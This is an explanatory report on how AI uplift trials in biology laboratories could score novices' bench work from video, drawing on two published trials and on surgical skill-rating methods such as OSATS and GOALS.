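# Scoring laboratory skill and protocol deviations from video in trials of AI assistance

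## Why score the work as well as its product

An uplift trial compares people with and without access to an AI system on the same task. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets the AI system, usually on top of ordinary internet access, and the other gets the internet alone. Because assignment is random, researchers can attribute to the AI any difference between the arms that is too large for chance to explain. In biology laboratories, such trials test whether a chatbot could help an untrained person do work that normally takes training. The results matter both to people who hope AI will speed up science and to people who fear it will help someone make a biological weapon.

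A product measure scores what a participant's work yielded, such as the share of cells still alive or whether a DNA sequence is correct. A process measure scores how the participant did the work, for example by counting the errors at each step. Process measures require someone to observe the work, and video is convenient for this because several raters can watch the same recording as often as they like. Surgical educators already assess trainees this way, but laboratory uplift trials have mostly relied on product measures.

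*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper proposing standards for these experiments, collects several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tied the word to helping people who plan harm, while OpenAI has used it for the gain from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement, although a trial can find that AI made people perform worse.

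### Why knowledge tests are not enough

For a while, AI companies could argue that a model that did worse than biologists on written biology questions was unlikely to turn a novice into a biologist. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account given to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, by a researcher who co-authored the largest laboratory trial. AI also improves novices' written work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a test in which non-experts wrote laboratory procedures for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those using the internet alone.

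Writing a procedure down is different from carrying it out. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the largest trial, compares the gap to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving. Much of what an experienced biologist knows is tacit, meaning it is learned by doing and hard to put into words, such as how to keep stray microbes out of a dish or what healthy cells look like. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for a rise in what a novice can competently do at the bench, not in what the novice can describe.

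Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge is not much of an obstacle to misuse. They say the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on people's inexperience is a weak policy. Evidence on this dispute has to come from novices doing laboratory work. It would be very useful to know what mistakes they make, which a pass rate does not show.

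### The Active Site trial

Two public trials have put novices in a working laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the larger one, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The trial enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and offered 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. The AI arm could use the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out hazardous requests.

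Participants faced five tasks, each with a goal but no instructions. They had to find a procedure and choose materials from an inventory padded with irrelevant ones, and they could try again as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the code-named samples, and the staff who assessed them did not know which arm each sample came from. Success depended on a measurement, or assay, that varied by task, such as the colour of a liquid, a count of living cells or a DNA sequence.

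The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a non-pathogenic virus. Four people completed them with AI and five without.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
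| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences reached statistical significance among all 153 participants, though cell growing came close (P = 0.059). With only nine successes in total on the main outcome, one or two lucky people could have reversed which arm did better. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI arm also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

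So the trial rules out a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices and leaves a modest one open, but it does much less to explain why so many people in both arms failed. One clue comes from the chat transcripts, in which the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. The transcripts don't show whether participants followed the models' advice or how they then carried out the physical work.

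### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never done laboratory biology. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over three days, participants had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA, grow them, and have them make a protein from it. Each day had its own pass mark, based mostly on whether bacteria had grown overnight. A final test used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check for the protein. Everyone had two attempts. Observers watched throughout, and an expert offered help to anyone who was stuck, so the pass rates partly reflect the expert's help.

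The write-up is inconsistent about second attempts. According to the text, one more internet participant succeeded on the second attempt, but the table of individual results shows two (participants 1 and 5), and only two fits the text's total of three. By the table, one of five internet participants and three of five ChatGPT participants finished on the first attempt, and three and four had finished after the second. Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein for two of those three internet participants and three of those four ChatGPT participants. With five people in each arm, these results cannot establish uplift, and the team presents the study as a test of whether uplift can be measured.

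One person in each arm passed all three days but then handed in a sample that failed the protein test. Two product measures of the same work disagreed, and the table of passes and fails doesn't explain why.

The live observers caught problems that no assay would have detected. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that took video and voice, and they were badly confused when it kept referring to a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but users then complained that its long, over-detailed answers slowed them down. These are notes and anecdotes, with no count of how often each problem arose or measure of how much it affected the work. Still, they show that someone in the room can trace a novice's confusion to a particular piece of bad advice.

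### A worked example: the dye dilution

Active Site's first task is simple enough to show what a product measure leaves out. Participants used micropipettes to prepare 15 samples of tartrazine, a yellow food dye, at a series of dilutions. A micropipette is a hand-held tool for moving small volumes of liquid, typically a millilitre or less. The user sets the volume on a dial and fits a disposable plastic tip, then presses a plunger to a first stop, dips the tip in the liquid and lets the plunger rise to draw liquid in. Pressing past the first stop to a second one pushes out the last of the liquid. A beginner who presses to the second stop before drawing liquid in will take too much.

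A plate reader, which measures how much light each sample absorbs, then supplied two numbers:

- error = 100 × |measured value − reference value| ÷ reference value
- coefficient of variation (CV) = 100 × standard deviation of repeat samples ÷ their mean

To pass, a participant needed both an error and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 5% or less for every dilution. Suppose the correct reading is 100. Three repeats of 92, 92 and 92 have an error of 8% and a CV of zero. Repeats of 93, 100 and 107 average 100, so the error is zero, but the CV is 7%. Both sets fail. The first suggests a consistent mistake, such as a miscalculated volume or a misread dial, and the second suggests unsteady technique. The assay therefore narrows things down a little, but still leaves several possible causes in each case.

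The task was harder than the staff expected. On the second day they added an easier milestone of 10% on both numbers, so that participants could move on to other tasks. Anyone who had not reached it by day 10 could move on anyway. Most participants eventually passed. Those in the AI arm needed a median of 5 attempts, and those in the internet arm needed 8.

That gap may be chance. Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in attempts on this task, although one of their two comparisons of speed did favour the AI arm (a median of 2.0 days against 3.1, P = 0.016). If the gap is real, at least five explanations would fit it, and a person watching the bench could begin to tell them apart:

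- The AI arm had better plans. Perhaps the chatbot got the arithmetic right, while people in the internet arm measured out the wrong volumes with perfectly steady hands. Carrying out a wrong plan correctly is a planning error.
- The AI arm had better technique, with fewer wrong plunger strokes, loose tips and unmixed tubes. Carrying out a right plan wrongly is an execution error.
- Both arms started out equally bad, but people with AI worked out sooner what had gone wrong. Recordings of successive attempts would show whether they changed the right thing.
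- The arms differed in when they chose to submit. Someone who practises before handing anything in will log fewer attempts. Dividing the medians gives roughly two and a half attempts a day in both arms, which counts against this, but it is a crude sum and the two medians may not describe the same people.
- The rooms differed. The arms worked in separate spaces, so a badly calibrated pipette, or one skilled neighbour worth copying, could have shifted a whole arm.

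The result's implications for AI depend on which of these explanations is true. Help with arithmetic would be unsurprising. It would be more striking if text on a screen had improved people's handling of a pipette, and that would bear directly on the argument about tacit knowledge. The last explanation has nothing to do with AI. Video would not settle everything, because a recording of someone dialling in the wrong volume does not show where the number came from. A rater would also need the chat or search log from the same minute.

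### Two senses of "deviation"

In a laboratory trial, "protocol" can mean either the procedure for the bench work or the rules of the trial itself. Hong and colleagues use the second meaning when they list "protocol deviations" in their statistical plan, alongside withdrawals and dropouts. Their "per-protocol" group is likewise the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, regardless of how they carried out the bench work.

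Scoring requires separate terms for protocol deviations and trial-rule breaches. A protocol deviation is any departure, harmful or not, from the reference protocol, which is the written procedure against which a rater compares a participant's actions. Skipping the mixing step in the dye dilution is a protocol deviation. A trial-rule breach is a departure from the rules of the experiment, such as a member of the internet arm consulting a chatbot. A participant can do either without the other. For example, a control participant who secretly asks ChatGPT for the volumes and then pipettes flawlessly has broken the trial's rules without deviating from the protocol.

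A protocol deviation is part of what the trial sets out to measure, whereas a breach undermines the comparison itself. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned AI use by control groups among the main threats to that comparison, since it makes the control arm look more like the AI arm. Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and network it supplied, and asked participants in the internet arm about AI use when they left the study. Of the 76, four admitted using AI, 65 denied it and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four changed none of the conclusions, though the count of four depends on participants' candour.

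The term "protocol deviation" is also hard to apply to Active Site, because the staff gave participants no official procedures to deviate from. Anyone scoring the bench work would first have to write a reference protocol, and a participant could depart from it and still produce perfect dye.

### No trial has yet reported scores from video

Neither paper reports scores from video. Active Site had safety officers oversee the participants continuously, but it describes collecting only forms, laboratory notebooks, assay results and logs of computer use. The Los Alamos team reports what its observers noticed but does not report any ratings.

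As of early December 2026, no other public trial fills the gap. AISI has run its own laboratory studies and states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample size or scoring method for these studies and doesn't mention video, though it hopes to release more of the results. The second finding seems at odds with Active Site's, where heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success at growing cells. It is also hard to interpret, because keener participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), the latest work on the Active Site trial, finds that the models often gave bad advice, but it draws on participants' transcripts and not on footage. A trial team that wants tested ways of scoring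 hands-on work has to look outside the uplift literature, mainly to surgery.

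## Recording bench work so that it can be scored

A laboratory trial can use surgical scoring methods only if raters can see the work. In keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), the surgeon watches video from a camera inside the body, so a recording of it gives raters the surgeon's own view. A laboratory bench is more like open surgery because someone has to choose where to put the cameras, and every position leaves something out.

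Researchers have already filmed bench work closely, though not to score novices. *FineBio* (2024), a video dataset of biological experiments, contains 226 recordings of 32 people carrying out basic laboratory protocols. Five fixed cameras and one head-mounted camera captured each run. The participants had done such work before. The team left three videos with major procedural errors out of its evaluation, but footage of such errors would be the most useful kind for an uplift trial.

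### Camera positions and their blind spots

For the dye dilution, a team would probably want one camera above the bench, one on the participant's head and one pointing at the pipette.

| Camera | What a rater can see | What a rater is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | Order of steps, tip changes, timing, a tip brushing the bench | The volume dial, the plunger's stops, anything under the participant's hands or head |
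| Head-mounted | Whatever the participant is facing, including labels and displays | A sleeve touching an open tube at the edge of view; the bench, whenever the participant turns to a screen |
| Instrument-facing | The dial setting, the plunger stroke, bubbles, whether the tip is under the surface | The rest of the bench, and the pipette itself once it leaves the frame |

None of these views shows the volume delivered. A rater may see the dial at 100 microlitres and a smooth stroke while a loose tip delivers 93. A balance that logs the weight of the tube would measure the volume, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. Clear liquids are also hard to tell apart on video. Concentrated tartrazine is yellow, but its weakest dilutions look much like water, as does any other colourless liquid on the bench. A rater can see a tip touch a surface that should have stayed clean, but not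 whether the tip picked up any microbes, so the accurate entry is "tip touched the bench" and not "sample contaminated".

A camera can easily miss part of a hands-on medical procedure. In *Notes from the Field*, two trained assessors scored 18 insertions of a catheter into a large vein, both in person and from video. Part of the drape handling was out of view in 17 of the 18 recordings, and part of the wire handling in 13. The overall scores did not differ between live and video rating, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed these gaps in the recordings.

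*Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure* (Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues, 2023) is the surgical study whose filming setup is closest to a camera over a bench. One overhead camcorder filmed four trainees repairing forearm fractures on cadavers, and five surgeons scored the recordings. The estimated agreement among the surgeons was high, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the scores reflected only real differences between performances. With only four trainees, however, the confidence interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99, so the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from poor to nearly perfect. The study did not compare the video scores with live scores.

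The interviews with the surgeons are more informative than the coefficient. The surgeons liked being able to rewind after a lapse of attention. They complained that trainees moved out of the picture, that a single view hid how trainees worked with an assistant, and above all that the sound was poor. Several could not make out the trainees' explanations, and one wanted better audio to judge how much a trainee had been prompted before answering correctly. Being able to judge prompting would matter in a trial like the Los Alamos one, where an expert helped people who were stuck.

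Participants may struggle to place their own cameras. Some of the volunteers who tried the video version of ChatGPT for Romero-Severson and colleagues found it difficult to give it a good view of their workspace. That camera was for the AI, not for raters, but the difficulty would be the same. Medical students did better in *Comparison of Personal Video Technology for Teaching and Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2019). They filmed themselves stitching at a benchtop with phones and laptops, some on stands made from glove boxes and bulldog clips, and two investigators rated image quality across all devices at 3.8 out of 5. Still, an uplift trial has little reason to give novices this extra job, since staff can fix the cameras in place, mark the edges of the frame on the bench with tape and film a practice run.

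### Clocks, labels and storage

If a trial uses several cameras and a chat log, their clocks have to match. *FineBio* used a QR-code timecode to align its cameras to within 30 milliseconds. An uplift trial needs that precision only to follow a single plunger stroke from one camera to another. A second or two is close enough to connect a chatbot's answer with the volume someone then sets on the pipette. The simplest method is to film the same running clock with every camera at the start and end of each session, and to set the computer log by that clock. Filming it twice shows whether a camera's clock has drifted.

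Labels solve much of the clear-liquid problem. If staff print a large code on the cap and side of each tube, raters can read it from above or from the front and look up what the tube held at the start. The codes can't identify a liquid once a participant pours it into an unlabelled tube. They also should not reveal which materials are correct, since choosing materials from an inventory with extra items was part of the task at Active Site.

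Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret identifier for submitting samples and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. Recordings need a third code, so that a rater who overhears a pseudonym cannot connect it to a recording.

Long sessions also require more power and storage. In the comparison of personal devices, single-lens reflex and sports cameras gave the best pictures, but laptops worked best for tasks longer than about 45 minutes because of their batteries and storage. A four-hour session needs mains power and a large disk. At 5 megabits per second, a reasonable rate for compressed high-definition video, each camera fills 9 gigabytes per session. Recording every participant with three cameras in a trial the size of Active Site's would take about 160 terabytes. The team would want to keep an untouched original of each recording and give raters a masked copy.

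### How much of the footage to score

Active Site's 153 participants each had 39 four-hour sessions, so filming everyone throughout would have produced up to 153 × 39 × 4 = 23,868 hours of footage per camera position, or about 22,600 hours at the average attendance of 37 sessions. A rater who watched for 30 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, would need 17 years to watch all 23,868 hours once, and having a second rater watch the same footage would double the total viewing time.

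Marking events in a video takes longer than watching it. For *PhysLab*, Zou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 31 hours of video of students doing physics experiments. Two annotators independently timed the steps in every recording, 3,873 actions in all, and 23 students labelled objects and interactions in 4,500 still frames. At the same density, Active Site's footage would contain about three million actions. The real number would be lower because novice biologists spend a lot of time reading and waiting.

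Raters can skip some of that. In *Toward reliable operative assessment*, ten surgeons scored recordings of 29 senior trainees and could fast-forward at will. Fast-forwarding would work well for an incubation at the bench, but during pipetting a rater could miss an error such as reusing a dirty tip, which takes only a second or two.

Scoring everything is the only way to be reasonably sure of catching a rare error that nobody thought to look for. Even then, raters sometimes stop paying attention. *Notes from the Field* lists 26 discrepancies between live and video scores, and attributes three to inattention while watching the video and one to inattention at the bedside.

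Scoring only the critical steps takes raters far less time. For the dye, they might watch the dial setting, the draw, the dispensing and the mixing for each of the 15 samples. If that took half an hour per attempt, scoring one attempt from each participant would take about 77 hours. But the cause of a failure may lie outside the chosen steps, for example when someone picked up the wrong bottle ten minutes earlier, and an omitted step leaves no clip to select. Someone also has to find the critical steps in the footage first, unless participants scan a tube or press a button when they begin each one.

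Some evidence from surgery suggests that cutting footage down can hide a real effect. Scott and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring operative performance after laparoscopic skills training*, randomly assigned 22 junior surgical residents to two weeks of skills training or to a control group. Raters then scored gallbladder removals both live and from tapes edited down to about ten minutes. The trained group did better than the control group in the live scores but not in the tape scores, and the two sets of scores barely correlated. The study can't separate the effect of editing from that of video itself. Still, missing a real difference between arms should be the main concern in an uplift trial, because the trial's purpose is to detect one.

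The third option is a random sample. Two random sessions from each participant would make 306 sessions, or 1,224 hours. That is enough to estimate the frequency of common errors, but not of rare ones. The sample would have a 5% chance of missing an error that occurred independently in one session in 100, and a 74% chance of missing one that occurred in one session in 1,000. Random sampling also breaks up tasks that run over several days, so a rater might see cells die on Thursday without having seen the mistake on Monday.

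The trial arms may also progress at different speeds. If people with AI finish the dye task sooner, a random sample of sessions will show the two arms doing different work. Sampling attempts instead of sessions, such as each person's first and last attempt at the dye task, avoids this problem.

Whatever the method, participants shouldn't choose the footage. Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled seven studies that scored surgeons from video. In at least four, the surgeons picked a "representative" recording themselves. Novices given the same choice would presumably leave out their failed attempts.

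For a trial of Active Site's size, it seems most sensible to score the critical steps in every participant's first attempt, plus a small random sample of whole sessions to find errors outside those steps.

### Hiding the arm from raters

A rater who knows that a participant had AI may unintentionally score more generously or more harshly. Blinding raters is easy when the arms differ only in what happened before filming. In *Laparoscopic training on virtual-reality simulators or live pigs*, participants returned 14 days after training and all did the same simulated operation. Their recordings were labelled only with a number, and two experts scored them independently. An uplift trial could do the same by ending with a test in which nobody has AI, but that would measure what participants had learned rather than what they could do with a chatbot.

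Raters are harder to blind when the video shows the intervention being tested. In *Performance with robotic surgery versus 3D- and 2D-laparoscopy*, the rater didn't know who was operating or whether a laparoscopic surgeon had a 2D or 3D display, but could always recognise the robot because its instruments looked different. A chat window visible in the recording would reveal a participant's trial arm just as clearly.

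The best way to keep scorers blind is to keep the laptop outside the frame. If that isn't possible, an editor can crop the picture or cover the screen with an opaque box. This is easy with a fixed camera but tedious with a head-mounted one, because the screen moves across the picture whenever the participant looks around. Head-mounted footage is therefore the worst choice for blind scoring, even if it gives good close-ups.

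A participant's behaviour can also reveal which arm they are in. Both arms at Active Site had smartphones supplied by the study, and 60% of the AI arm uploaded images to the models. A rater who sees someone photograph a dish and then read for a minute will conclude that the person is in the AI arm. An editor could replace such moments with blank footage of the same length, which preserves the timing of the work before and after.

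The room can also reveal the arm. If the arms have separate rooms, as at Active Site, a rater who learns that the AI arm has the grey benches will know the arm in every recording. Identical mats that fill the frame, identical lamps and a swap of rooms halfway through would be safer than putting both arms in one room, which would also solve this problem but could let participants in the internet arm overhear the chatbot's advice.

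The investigators in the comparison of personal devices muted their footage to help conceal who was in it, but the orthopaedic surgeons badly missed hearing what trainees said. A trial can conceal identities and still use the sound by scoring in two passes. Raters first score silent, masked footage and lock their scores. They then get the sound and the chat log to trace where any wrong volumes came from. The second pass isn't blind, so the team should report the locked scores alongside its results.

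To check whether the masking worked, the team can ask raters, after they finish scoring, to guess each participant's arm. With 100 recordings split evenly between the arms, someone guessing at random will get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time. A rater who gets 75 right has noticed a difference between the arms, but it may be the quality of the work. If AI helps, and the rater expects it to, good pipetting will lead to correct guesses even when the masking is perfect. One way to separate the two explanations is to show other people a few seconds of each recording from before the participant touches anything. If they can guess the arm from that footage, the room or the framing is revealing it.

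### Whether video scores match live scores

The comparisons of live and video scoring come from surgery and other medical procedures, so they apply to bench work only by analogy. The studies of keyhole surgery had mixed results. In *Evaluating intraoperative laparoscopic skill*, Vassiliou, Feldman and colleagues (2007) had two observers in the operating theatre score five novice and five experienced surgeons on GOALS, a rating scale for keyhole skill. Four other surgeons scored the recordings blind. The two video raters who had used GOALS before agreed closely with the average live score (ICCs of 0.86 and 0.94). The two who had not used it had ICCs of 0.76 and 0.39, and the rater with the lower ICC was the only one who could not tell the novices from the experienced surgeons. This suggests that practice with the scale matters more than being in the room, but there were only four video raters.

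A larger study, *Direct observation versus endoscopic video recording-based rating* (Nickel, Hendrie and colleagues, 2016), was less encouraging. It tested 58 medical students, 15 junior residents and six experts on gallbladder removal from dead pigs. Expert raters scored each performance live and then from the internal camera's recording, and the two scores correlated at only 0.33. Live scoring was better at distinguishing the experts from everyone else, and the team concluded that it should remain the standard. The correlation may be low partly because 73 of the 79 participants were beginners, who differed little in skill. If so, an uplift trial would have the same problem, because all its participants are beginners.

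Results are better for open procedures, which look more like bench work. Mackenzie, Pasley and colleagues (2017), in *Head-camera video recordings of trauma core competency procedures*, filmed residents operating on the arms and legs of cadavers. Two evaluators scored them in the room, and five others scored 96 recordings of 12 surgeons, made before and after training, without knowing which were which. On three of the four procedures, live and video scores did not differ significantly, and the video raters could tell work done before training from work done after it. They could not do so on the fourth, exposing an artery in the upper arm. The team also reports total agreement between live and video evaluators on recognising errors, which would matter for a trial that counts errors, but the figure it gives is a statistical test that found no difference. Two raters can report equally many errors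 without picking the same ones.

A trial should also avoid switching between live and video scoring partway through. Frithioff, Frendø and colleagues (2023), in *Are Video Recordings Reliable for Assessing Surgical Performance?*, had three experts judge the finished bone drilling of 18 residents (a product measure), both in person and on video. The experts agreed with one another about equally well either way, but some of them scored differently when they changed method, and the team advises using one or the other. If a camera failed in the AI arm's room and staff filled the gap with a live observer's scores, the change of method could account for some of the difference between the arms.

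Live observers are still worth having as a check. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend several, each taking notes independently, with clear rules about when to step in. If the observers also scored a random subset of sessions, the trial could measure how well video scores match live ones. That agreement can't be inferred from studies of gallbladder surgery.

### Consent and the effect of being filmed

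Participants at both Active Site and Los Alamos gave written consent, and Active Site already tracked what its participants did on its computers. Video also records faces and voices, and it leaves a lasting record of embarrassing mistakes. The medical students who filmed their own stitching placed their cameras to keep their faces out of the picture, and a camera pointed at a bench can do the same. A consent form should state who will watch the footage, how long the team will keep it and whether anyone may use it to train an AI model. Participants may well agree to let two raters watch the footage but refuse to have it included in a public dataset.

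The team should ask for consent to filming before assigning the arms. If people can refuse after they learn their arm, refusals may differ between arms, and so will the people left on video. Masking the screen can also keep hazardous advice from outside raters. Active Site's models ran without the usual safety classifiers, so a legible chat window could show such advice.

Mathias (2018), in *Effectiveness of video vs live observation in improving OR teamwork*, summarises a study that bears on whether filming changes how people work. It covered 1,410 briefings in operating theatres. Teams met the standard for recognising who was on the team in 87% of the 325 briefings with a live observer, but in only 44% of the 1,085 recorded on video. People may behave better with an observer standing there. But the live and recorded briefings were different ones, and whoever scored the videos may have missed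 things said quietly. The study also compares a camera with an observer, whereas a trial needs to know how a camera compares with no observation at all.

If filming affects both arms equally, it won't bias the comparison between them. It could still make the comparison less sensitive, because people who take more care on camera make fewer slips, leaving fewer for AI to prevent. It might also help the comparison by deterring participants in the internet arm from secretly using a chatbot. At Los Alamos, observers watched the participants, so cameras would probably have changed their behavior less than in an unsupervised room. A team could test the effect of filming by telling participants before a few randomly chosen sessions that the cameras will be off, then comparing the plate reader's results with those from filmed sessions.

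## Rating scales taken from surgery

Raters need a way to score what they see in a trial's videos. Surgical educators faced the same problem with their trainees in the 1990s. *Objective assessment of technical skills in surgery* (Moorthy, Munz and colleagues, 2003) describes the methods training programmes had relied on until then. Exams tested knowledge, and in one study residents' exam results were unrelated to their technical skill. Logbooks recorded which operations a trainee had done but not how well. Supervisors judged trainees by watching them, but even senior surgeons disagreed a good deal about the same trainee. In Britain, shorter working hours and other pressures had also nearly halved the number of operations trainees experienced, which left less time to notice and help a weak trainee.

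Martin, Regehr and colleagues in Toronto responded with the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which they tested in *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997). They modelled it on a medical exam in which students move between timed stations, perform a task at each and are marked against fixed criteria.

### How OSATS works

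An OSATS exam has six stations, and at each one the trainee performs a set procedure within a fixed time. Some versions use live animals and others use bench models, which are imitation or animal body parts on a table. A surgeon watches and scores the work. The scoring has three parts: a checklist, a pass/fail judgement and a global rating scale (Hiemstra, 2012, *Acquiring minimally invasive surgical skills*).

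The checklist is specific to the procedure. It lists actions, and the rater marks each one done or not done. A checklist for the dye dilution might include "sets the dial to the planned volume", "fits a new tip" and "mixes the tube before drawing from it". The score is the number of actions done.

For the pass/fail judgement, the rater decides whether the performance was good enough. An exam can also use a passing score. *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (De Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov) applied passing scores to an eight-station version of the exam that 133 first-year residents in Toronto took between 2002 and 2012.

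The global rating scale is the same for every procedure. The rater gives each of seven aspects of skill a mark from 1 to 5. The form describes what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5, and the rater uses 2 and 4 for work that falls in between. In condensed form, the descriptions that Moorthy and colleagues print are:

| Item | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for tissue | Often uses needless force or causes damage with the wrong use of instruments | Careful, with occasional accidental damage | Handles tissue well throughout, with minimal damage |
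| Time and motion | Many unnecessary moves | Efficient, with some unnecessary moves | As economical as possible |
| Instrument handling | Repeatedly tentative or awkward | Competent, but sometimes stiff | Fluid, never awkward |
| Knowledge of instruments | Often asks for or uses the wrong one | Knows most names and picks a suitable one | Clearly familiar with all those needed |
| Use of assistants | Places them badly or ignores them | Uses them well most of the time | Always uses them to best advantage |
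| Flow and forward planning | Often stops or has to discuss the next move | Plans ahead and makes steady progress | Moves effortlessly from step to step |
| Knowledge of the procedure | Needs instruction at most steps | Knows all the important parts | Familiar with every part |

The seven marks add up to a total between 7 and 35. Hiemstra merged the two items about instruments, so her totals ran from 6 to 30. No earlier study provided a benchmark, so she set the threshold for good performance at 24, an average of 4 per item. Other teams report the average mark instead of the total. Either way, every item counts equally, so a surgeon can offset a low mark for damaging tissue with a high mark for placing assistants well.

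Papers often use "OSATS" to mean only the global rating scale, as Hiemstra does. A claim that OSATS is reliable or valid may therefore not apply to the checklist.

Two later scales adapt the idea to keyhole surgery. The Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS) has five items: depth perception, use of both hands together, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. The Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) keeps the first three, and the five-item version that recent studies use adds sensitivity to force and control of the robot. Both scales include depth perception because surgeons who work from a screen can misjudge distance. This item matters much less for someone looking directly at a rack of tubes. Using both hands together is still relevant in the laboratory, for example when someone holds a tube and its cap in one hand while pipetting with the other.

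### Checklists against global scales

Raters using a checklist score whether each step was done, while raters using a global scale score how skillfully the person worked. Suppose two people prepare the dye samples and both complete every action on the list, but one works smoothly while the other drips, hesitates and redraws. They get the same checklist score but very different global ratings. If a third person works skillfully but forgets to mix one tube, the omission may not affect the global rating, even though it could spoil every sample made from that tube.

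In surgery, global scales have mostly done better than checklists. Martin and colleagues had 20 residents take the exam twice, once on live animals and once on bench models. Only the global ratings separated residents at different levels of training, and they did so in both formats. Internal consistency, which measures how well the parts of a test agree, was moderate to high for the global ratings in both formats (0.61 to 0.74). The checklist reached that range only on live animals. Moorthy and colleagues cite a later comparison by members of the same group, in which the checklist was less reliable than the global scale and added nothing to it.

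This result counts against the usual argument for checklists, that they leave the rater nothing to interpret. One possible explanation is that junior residents already know the steps of a simple operation. If nearly all of them complete the checklist, it can't separate good performances from very good ones. Many novices in an uplift trial don't know the steps, so a checklist might reveal more about them than it did about residents, but studies of surgical residents can't establish that.

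A little evidence also favours combining the two. Balvardi (2021), in *Validity of video-based intraoperative self-assessment by surgical trainees*, had 11 trainees score 35 videos of their own gallbladder operations with GOALS and with a scale that adds procedure-specific items. Balvardi tested five predictions about how valid scores should behave, for example that they would match an expert's. The data supported two for GOALS and three for the combined scale, whose scores also differed between simple and complex cases. This is a small advantage, especially with so few trainees.

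A checklist has a further problem in a trial like Active Site's, where participants find their own procedure. One participant might make the 15 dye samples by diluting each tube from the one before, and another might make every tube directly from the stock. The second participant would lose points on a checklist written for the first route, even if the dye came out perfectly. The list should therefore contain only actions that any sound route requires, such as mixing a tube before drawing from it. For most trials, it seems best to use a short list of this kind alongside a global scale and report the two scores separately.

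### Evidence that the ratings mean something

The usual first test of a rating scale is whether experienced people score higher than beginners. Surgical global scales generally pass it, as Martin and colleagues found with OSATS. Hiemstra used a harder test, whether scores rise with practice. Supervisors rated nine residents during 319 operations of 19 kinds. Scores on the 6-to-30 scale rose by about 1.1 points each time a resident repeated the same procedure (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.77) and levelled off after about eight repeats.

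That is encouraging for a trial in which people learn over several weeks, but the supervisors weren't blinded. They knew the residents and may have expected them to improve. The people using the form also didn't think it was objective. On a scale from 1 (subjective) to 5 (objective), the residents' median rating was 2 and the supervisors' was 3.

Telling experts from beginners is also a weak test of a scale, because almost any measure would pass it, including speed or how confident someone looks. An uplift trial needs a scale that distinguishes between novices in ways that affect the result.

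*Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known evidence that skill ratings relate to patient outcomes. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The team compared these ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky each case was. Complications occurred in 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those treated by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively.

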